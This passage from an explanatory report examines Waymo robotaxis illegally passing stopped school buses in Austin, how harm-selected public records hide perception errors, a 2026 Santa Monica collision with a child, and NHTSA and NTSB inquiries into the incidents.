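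Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. But a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week across the country in autumn 2025, so Austin's 1.5 violations a week come to less than one per million miles, but the rate per stopped bus could still be high.

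### Incidents that never reach a public record

Austin's violations are known because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A district without them might have recorded none. Most public records begin with a death, an injury, a video or a complaint. If a detector misses a man in a pale shirt on the far pavement and the car drives safely past him, no agency will hear of it. The records also omit the rare combinations that cars handled well, so nobody can use them to calculate how often such combinations lead to errors.

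Selecting cases by harm can also include ones with no perception error. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. Schmidt and colleagues do not classify this kind of case under perception, and the more relevant question is whether the car should have been going more slowly.

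Companies seldom publish their perception systems' output from an incident. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, showing the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and for extra views of perception where those didn't explain the car's behaviour. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses. The answers could show whether the cars misread the buses' lights or recognised them and drove on, but even the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

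The NTSB, which published the second-by-second account of the Uber crash, is still investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 25 March 2026 that Audacy reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.
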